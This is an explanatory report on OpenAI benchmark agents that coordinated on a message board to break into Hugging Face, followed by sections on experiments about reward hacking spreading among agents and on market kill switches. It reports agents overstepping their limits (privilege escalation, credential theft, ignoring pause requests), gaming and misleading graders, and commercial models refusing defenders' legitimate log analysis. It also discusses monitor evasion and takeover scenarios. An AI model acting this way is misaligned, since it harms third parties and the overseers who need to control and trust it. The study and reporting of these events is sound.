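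At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of its own credentials, and at 16:07 agents ran a command on one of the company's servers for the first time. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, reports that at 22:43 a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several groups of servers, because Hugging Face had mistakenly given the account behind it far too much power. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

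On 12 July the agents collected passwords for databases and other internal services and read private data. Early on 13 July they downloaded private source code. Hugging Face's security team then cut off their access, and the last recorded action came at 14:14, about 46 hours after the first command.

A large share of the agents on the message board had already stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. The eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack were all gone by early that day. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. The remaining agents still took thousands of actions before Hugging Face shut them out.

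The damage was limited. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with hacking benchmarks, and Hugging Face found no changes to its public models and datasets. It could replace the stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not take back what the agents had copied. Agents had also put some private data in public datasets, where it stayed for a time. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to a cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

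### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. The company could tell that AI agents had done it but did not know whose they were. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data.

Meanwhile, agents were still at work inside OpenAI. On 19 July some of them, running on a different unreleased model, found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later.

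At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. By 15:59 they had full control of the underlying server. In this case, the agents acted faster than people who had already received an alert. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack through this request. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The next day OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible.

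### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Over those 108 hours the average is one action every 22 seconds. The daily counts come from noze's summary, and the gaps follow from them:

| Day in July | Recovered actions | Average gap | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 21 seconds | Escaping and setting up a base |
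| 10 | 1,135 | 76 seconds | Looking for ways in |
| 11 | 7,677 | 11 seconds | Taking over servers |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22 seconds | Exploring the internal network |
| 13 (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 45 seconds | Copying data and cleaning up |

These are minimum figures. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it counted the actions "we were able to recover", mostly from logs on the agents' outside base. That is only about 25 actions for each agent that joined the attack, so the agents probably did far more than Hugging Face could see.

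Even so, the recorded actions came far more slowly than the trades from Knight Capital's router, which made about 1,500 a second. On the busiest day the actions were eleven seconds apart on average, more than forty times as long as a simple human reaction takes. If reviewers had checked every action and spent 30 seconds on each, Little's law implies that an average of 1.4 of them would have been working at any moment, and 2.7 on the busiest day, so three people at a time could have kept up.

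Nobody had such a list. The agents sent their commands through ordinary public websites and disguised the contents, and a plain search of the logs afterwards found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face said most of the actions failed. Several of its security systems raised alerts during the attack, but the company did not treat them as urgent enough or connect them in time. An AI system that sorts security alerts eventually connected them. The attack peaked on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

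An agent loses little when an attempt fails, so it can keep trying until one is likely to succeed. If, hypothetically, one attempt in 5,000 finds a way in, a person who makes 100 attempts has about a 2% chance of success, while agents that make 17,600 have about a 97% chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it probably understates the agents' chances, because they learned from failures and shared what worked. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the attacker also changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Registering one web address had disabled every copy of WannaCry, but defenders had no comparable single measure here until Hugging Face cut off access altogether.

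### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

Hugging Face wrote its timeline as if one agent had carried out the break-in, because a victim sees actions but can't easily tell how many agents took them. Wijk and colleagues could count the agents because OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before taking them.

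OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them met on the board. By the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about one every six seconds, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were instances of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at hard tasks and work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual safeguards.

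Most of the agents on the board were also alike in having tasks they could not solve. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This was a correlated failure, in which instances of the same model got stuck in the same way and turned to the same forbidden source of help.

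The message board began when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grading worked and how to fool it. In July OpenAI had thought they went there for the answers, but within hours the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to expect a second check on whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags at the start, and the break-in gained them nothing.

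#### How they divided the work

PHASEONE10841 had little of its computing budget left when a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared on the board. The first agent passed its notes and unfinished projects to the second, which then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many agents passed on parts of their assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 transcripts at random, and nine belonged to agents whose work traced back to the second agent.

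During the attack, a few agents assigned separate "lanes" to the others. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. One agent would own a file, and others could post a hold or a veto before anyone changed it. Some set up mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began signing important messages cryptographically.

The agents could reuse each other's discoveries almost at once. After the first server disclosed its credentials on 11 July, another agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. In the Toronto experiment, a password that one copy of the AI worm found also became available to all the others. Those copies belonged to one program, whereas OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and had not been told to cooperate.

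Together, the agents achieved some results that no single agent could have. An agent normally cannot learn how the grading works, because it shuts down when it submits its answer. Several agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they shut down. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the rest useful information. One kind of agent looked for others that had almost used up their budgets and pressed them to take such risks. Some agents also altered parts of their own records to mislead the grader, and Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious tests of such changes in about 7% of the transcripts.

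The agents also got in each other's way. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. Forty seconds was too short even for other agents, let alone for any person watching. Some agents ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues can't say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents did not find a general way to fool the grading during the period studied.

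They think the agents joined the attack partly because helping the board's research looked useful and partly because agents generally tend to help their peers. OpenAI adds that agents did not reliably distrust goals that came from other agents. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on how cheating spreads among agents, a question that a single incident cannot answer.

### Too much evidence for people to read

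The investigators had a similar problem, because there was too much for people to read. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need 583 hours, or 73 working days, and many messages make no sense without their context. The transcripts were far longer, and many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If all 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens, they would hold about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them.

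Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. They estimate they used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large part of the data while preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

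The analysis is harder to trust because it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been acting deceptively. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had been. The main counts are probably sound, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their accounts of what particular agents meant are less certain.

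Hugging Face also used AI to analyze the evidence. Its AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job the company would have expected to take days. Forlini reports that staff first tried Anthropic's models through the ordinary commercial service, but the models refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. The refusals delayed the defenders, while the attacking agents, whose safeguards OpenAI had removed, faced no such obstacle. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

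### Rogue agents or a cheat in an exam

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed with newspaper reports that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated at its task by combining known kinds of attack, and that OpenAI had been slightly reckless to let it get that far.

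The full reports, which came out after Woodward spoke on 22 July, support him on the motive, since nearly everything the agents did was an attempt to pass a test. But the agents did not simply follow their instructions, which allowed them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face went beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that noted this and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean that the model had malicious goals of its own.

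Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, considers the incident a major warning. Writing for herself, she said it felt more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers, to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a lasting group of instances inside an AI company without its knowledge. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because these agents were trying to fool an automated grader and could have hidden much better from people if they had tried.

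Some of the evidence supports her. OpenAI overlooked the new message board for eleven days, and key material that agents left behind helped later ones regain control. But her estimate of more than halfway is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The agents depended on test runs that OpenAI had started and could stop, and Wijk and colleagues found no aim beyond passing the tests. To last, a hidden group of agents would need computing power it could use without anyone noticing, and these agents had not shown that they could keep any. The incident is good evidence that many instances can cooperate on a forbidden project for days, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with more power.

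The motive matters less to a company under attack. Hugging Face had to deal with 700 attackers whether they were trying to get its data or a better score.

Other reactions concerned OpenAI's conduct. Stephen Casper, of Harvard's Kennedy School, was surprised that OpenAI had only just started monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, which he thought should be standard. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware, thought OpenAI's first announcement was more publicity than apology. OpenAI later published far more and gave the outside investigators access that no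 law required, as Platformer noted.

Schneier asked why American prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Hutchins said one reason might be that the law covers people who knowingly break into a computer, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone.

### What OpenAI stopped and what it changed

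OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. Responders also disabled 311 stores on the package server that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI did not finish shutting down everything that ran on the research model and its close relatives until 23 July, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Its models were running in many places, whereas Knight Capital had one router to disconnect. OpenAI is now building tools that can stop agents throughout the company by type or task.

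OpenAI then removed the package server from the research environment. Two independent sets of network controls now stop high-risk agents from reaching the internet, directly or through another system. In July, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, had suggested that a test environment with no outside connection would have limited the breach, though he said he didn't know the details of OpenAI's. An effective safeguard was therefore available before the tests began, but it would have made them less convenient because agents would have needed their software installed in advance.

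OpenAI now also monitors its models' written reasoning during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule addresses the mistake the on-call staff made on 27 June, when they had an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI is also working on a circuit breaker that would end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

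If both targets are met, people will respond within about an hour. That would have been soon enough on 11 July, when the agents took more than six hours to get from their first command to administrator access, and on 19 July, when they read the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. An hour would be too slow to stop a single irreversible step, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

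OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible but flattering, because the company has since improved the monitoring to catch exactly this behaviour. These agents were also easy to monitor because they wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, even though they tried to disguise their actions from the grader. A later model might not reveal its plans this way.

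The safeguards on OpenAI's public products would also have helped. In the company's preliminary tests, the standard instructions and software around those products cut the rate at which agents attacked systems outside their task by more than a hundredfold. But a hundredfold cut would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

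## Experiments on how behaviour spreads among many agents

The 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face may have copied one another, or they may have been so alike that many would have misbehaved without any contact. We can't tell which from the incident, because nobody ran the same agents without a message board for comparison. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have brought together the agents most inclined to join in. Experiments can study copying and shared flaws separately.

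### A thousand copies with one flaw

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, the company should expect about 10 a day. It would see more than 20 on fewer than two days in a thousand, and none on about one day in 23,000.

Now suppose the agents are copies of one model with one flaw, and an input that triggers the flaw reaches all 1,000 of them on 1% of days. They all fail on those days and make no errors on the others, so the average is still 10 errors a day. A steady 10 errors a day would keep a small repair team in practice, but the shared flaw gives no warning before every agent fails at once. The company has a 60% chance of getting through 50 days without an error, and might reasonably conclude that its agents are safe.

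Adding agents spreads the risk only if their errors are independent. On the worst 5% of days, about 1.7% of 1,000 independent agents fail, and with 10,000 agents the figure falls to about 1.2%. With the shared flaw, the figure averages 20% however many agents there are, because every agent fails on one in five of those days. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of this result, using methods bank regulators apply to loans that default together. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. They also prove that monitoring cannot lower the risk of irreversible harm from a shared flaw, but this follows directly from their assumption that monitoring acts only after the harm.

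Copies of one model behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. The shared name did no harm, but in another experiment, agents flooded a shared system that could run only a limited number of jobs. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

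Larger groups can also follow a shared tendency more reliably. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which pairs of agents score points by choosing the same word. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word in every situation, then simulated large groups from those probabilities. Early luck often decided which word won in small groups, but in larger groups luck averaged out and the model's own tendencies decided. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on a particular word rose with group size from 63% to 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case a single agent preferred one word but groups of six or more favoured the other, so testing one copy would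 have wrongly predicted what those groups chose.

Using models from different companies may help less than expected, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, these tests measure knowledge and judgement, and models that make the same factual mistakes may still differ in whether they break rules.

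### Copying a teammate's cheat

Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, directly tested whether agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid wrote down the design, predictions and planned analysis of each experiment before running it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. Five of the six main models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied about 80% of the agents.

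Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. A cheating agent might write code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the test's wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file that showed their teammates' code from the previous round, usually with a label saying whether the system had accepted it.

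Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Teammates faced the same faulty test, so part of this gap could arise because some problems are easy to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file and varied their number. With one accepted cheat in the file, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when there was none. For GPT-5.6 Terra the share was 58%, compared with 17%.

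For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same change raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The starting rate is much higher than the 4% in the headline comparison, probably because of the wording of the instructions. Some agents read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that read this while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it and had an empty file. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that a visible cheat encourages other agents to cheat than of how often agents cheat to begin with.

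Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. One model's result can't establish why, but it suggests that copying is not inevitable and that a mixed team might include models that stop cheating from spreading.

### Rejection came too late

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the cheats, nearly all of them marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

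An agent that reads a cheat in the file learns both that cheating is tolerated and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the sign that cheating is tolerated, but agents can still see the method. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would work better, which would be the natural next experiment.

Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came before the system accepted the cheat. With one cheater in a team and no labels on the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Such a check acts before the first bad example spreads and does not need a person to watch the agents.

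The cheating habit mostly stayed within a conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. These models did not learn permanently from what they saw, so clearing their working memory removed most of the effect. Clearing memory would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents had practised sharing data during training.

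### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

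Copying did not cause all of this. In a network with 191 free agents, 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the early cheaters had not seen its code. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the file was empty. Seeing honest work fail may be enough to make some agents look for another way, which fits how OpenAI's agents gathered around tasks they could not solve.

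The result also depended heavily on the task. Vaid ran the networks on two programming problems, and on the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating can spread widely through a network, but only if its agents are inclined to cheat on the particular problem.

### The percolation threshold

Whether a fault dies out or reaches much of a network depends on a tipping point, which mathematicians call the percolation threshold. Nagaraj and Lee apply it to groups of agents. In their model, a fault starts in one agent and can pass along each link to another agent with a fixed probability:

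*β* = average number of links per agent × chance that a link passes the fault

If *β* is below 1, each faulty agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If *β* is above 1, the outbreak can grow exponentially, as the Slammer worm did, until it runs short of agents to infect. The share of the network it then reaches, *S*, satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*βS*), where e^(−*βS*) is the chance that no infected neighbour passes the fault to a given agent. A large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents when *β* is 1.2 and about 80% when it is 2. Even when *β* is above 1, some outbreaks die out early by chance.

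Suppose each agent has 20 links and each link passes a fault 10% of the time, so *β* is 2. If the company uses varied models and an attack that works on one often fails on another, the chance per link might drop to 4%. Then *β* is 0.8 and no large outbreak occurs. The company could instead split its agents into 16 equal groups with no links between them. A fault would still reach 80% of the group where it started, but only 5% of all agents. This would not protect against an attacker who could start in all 16 groups at once.

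A shared message board links every agent to every other instead of separating them. With 1,200 agents on one board, each has 1,199 links, so a fault can cross the threshold even if its chance of passing along each link is below 0.1%. It is therefore unsurprising that one agent's method for breaking into Hugging Face could draw in hundreds of others.

Separating computers is not enough if the agents on them can still talk. Nagaraj and Lee add a second network for persuasion, in which one agent asks another to do something harmful and the second agrees. Under their main assumption, the *β* values of the two networks add up. A technical network at 0.8 is below the threshold of 1 on its own, but persuasion at 0.4 brings the total to 1.2. If persuasion alone exceeds 1, splitting up the technical network no longer caps the outbreak. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has yet measured the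 values for a real group of agents.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a partial test of persuasion. It used an automated search to write messages that urged agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. Some of the messages were tested on a chain of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files after each meeting. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones such as a love of whales. Ideas also changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the supremacy of AI turned into a promise to keep a framework running until people set its goals. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Warnings may have worked better here than against an accepted cheat because, unlike a cheat, a love of whales does not help an agent finish its task.

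### Groups that correct their errors

Contact between agents can also repair damage. Anthropic asked three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They soon began to sabotage one another, for example by locking accounts and running scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. But in 98% of 120 runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce. In many successful runs, with various models, they removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. Two older models usually ended the conflict by force or never settled it, so the ability to make peace varied widely even among one company's models.

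Giving one agent the job of checking the others' work also helps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams whose members worked separately, without checking each other's results, multiplied errors by 17.2 compared with a single agent. Teams with a central coordinator multiplied them by 4.4, which is about three quarters lower but still worse than using a single agent.

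Agents can also notice an error without undoing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In a third of them, the agents detected the problem but never removed its effects. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often teams recover. It does suggest that a team with a checker can still fail if nobody acts on what the checker finds.

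### From the laboratory to real deployments

Groups of agents in laboratory experiments are more uniform than most real ones. Vaid's agents shared a model, instructions and a task with a built-in fault, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first example of cheating. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise expect ideas to survive less easily in a mixed population.

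However, the largest real case so far, the attack on Hugging Face, was much like the laboratory experiments. About 95% of the agents ran on one model, and all of them faced the same benchmark. A company that launches thousands of instances for one job creates similar conditions, so the experiments probably apply better to agents inside one company than to agents meeting on the open internet.

In other ways the experiments may understate the danger. Vaid's agents could not recruit each other or share tools beyond the code in the file, and each had at most 20 steps per round, whereas OpenAI's agents had days. The experiments also measure time in rounds rather than minutes. If each step took ten seconds, four full rounds would last about 13 minutes. If a person needed half an hour to notice the first cheat and work out what it meant, it would already have spread.

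## AI trading agents and the Bank of England's idea of a market-wide kill switch

Trading agents can influence one another without communicating directly, because every trade can move a price that other traders see. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, is studying what would happen if many agents reacted to the same price in the same way, and whether somebody should be able to halt trading across the whole market if they did.

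Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch on 30 June 2026 at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings when markets are already under stress, especially if the agents drift from their original goals. She also said that relying on a person to approve every action an agent takes "is unlikely to be realistic".

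Breeden mentions the kill switch in part of one sentence of the speech, in a list of questions for researchers to explore. The list includes whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include the public interest. It ends with whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden did not say who would operate such a switch or what would set it off.

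The Bank has not proposed a rule. It is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. Even so, Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the speech followed years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough. According to Popowicz (2026), Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

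The binding rules are older and apply whether a person or a program decides to trade. American exchanges must pause trading when prices move too far, and American brokers must check each order before it leaves the firm. European Union rules that took effect in 2018, when Britain was still a member, required every firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. Individual firms therefore already have kill switches, and Breeden is asking about one that would cover all of them.

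In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, discussed whether AI models could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These warnings concern what agents could do, and Hall's remarks did not create a rule.

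### No crash traced to AI agents so far

By early December 2026 nobody had publicly traced a market crash to AI agents. The simplest explanation is that few agents trade on their own. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, published a survey in October. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made. Only 22% had agents with what the survey called conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These figures cover all uses of agents at financial firms, so they don't show how many firms let an agent trade.

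The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, links recent market swings to the conflict in the Middle East, worries about government debt and changing expectations of AI companies' earnings. It adds that hedge funds, which often trade with borrowed money, helped to push up French borrowing costs by cutting their positions. It gives no sign that trading by AI contributed to the swings.

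The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators would have trouble recognising an agent. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, points out that researchers have no data on which traders rely on which algorithms. Many exchanges require orders to carry a label showing whether a program or a person entered them, but the label doesn't by itself distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary trading program. Regulators could ask the firms after a large crash, but they might never find out whether an agent was involved in a small one.

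### A model of who runs and who stays

There is no case to examine, so the argument rests on theory and simulation. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) offers the most explicit theory. Jon Danielsson works at the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann at the Bank of Canada, but the paper gives their own views, not their employers'. It adapts a standard model of financial panics in which many traders, some of them AI agents and the rest people, face a shock. Each trader must either run, which means selling or withdrawing money, or stay.

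The strength of the financial system, written *θ*, is the share of traders that can run before it breaks. If *θ* is 0.4, a crisis occurs when 40% or more run. Staying costs an amount *c*, such as the interest on money borrowed to hold shares, and earns *b* if there is no crisis:

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −*c* | *b* − *c* |

Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so a trader who stays either gains 1 or loses 1. Nobody knows *θ* exactly, and each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate. A trader who is undecided can't tell whether other traders' estimates are higher or lower than hers, so she has to treat every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that too few run to cause a crisis is then *θ* itself, and staying pays only if *θ* × *b* is greater than *c*. The system therefore breaks whenever

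*θ* < *c* ÷ *b*

With these numbers the threshold is 0.5. A system that could survive losing 40% of its traders still breaks, even though it would have survived if everyone had stayed. All the traders in the model are rational and working properly, and each leaves because the others might.

Danielsson and Uthemann explain why firms gain by selling early in a run. The first to sell get the best prices, and each sale lowers the price for the remaining firms, which gives them more reason to sell. Firms pursue profit while their survival is safe, but once it is in doubt they want cash at almost any price, and the last to sell may go bankrupt.

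AI enters the model in three ways. First, agents may estimate the system's strength more precisely than people do. If everyone's estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, a quarter of traders run needlessly when the true strength is 0.55, and three quarters run when it is 0.45. If AI cuts the maximum error to 0.01 and the threshold for running stays the same, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45.

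Agents may also draw on the same data and similar models. If all traders see the same figures, and know that the others see them too, the uncertainty that produced the threshold disappears. Even in a fairly strong system, with *θ* at 0.8, traders will all stay if they expect each other to stay, but they will all run, and the system will fail, if they expect a run. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so a false rumour could be enough to start a run. The correlated failures in the laboratory experiments came from a flaw that copies shared, whereas a run like this could happen with every agent working properly.

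Finally, agents act faster. Danielsson and Uthemann represent this by assuming that a person who tries to run gets out in time only with probability *p*, while an agent always does. If *μ* is the share of traders that are agents, the threshold becomes

*θ** = (*c* ÷ *b*) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*]

The part in square brackets is the largest share of traders that could escape. If *c* ÷ *b* stays at 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, a market with only human traders breaks when its strength is below 0.3. The threshold rises to 0.4 when half the traders are agents and to 0.5 when all of them are. If every strength from 0 to 1 were equally likely, replacing all the people with agents would raise the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%. Human slowness protects the market in this model because people who fail to get out in time leave their money in.

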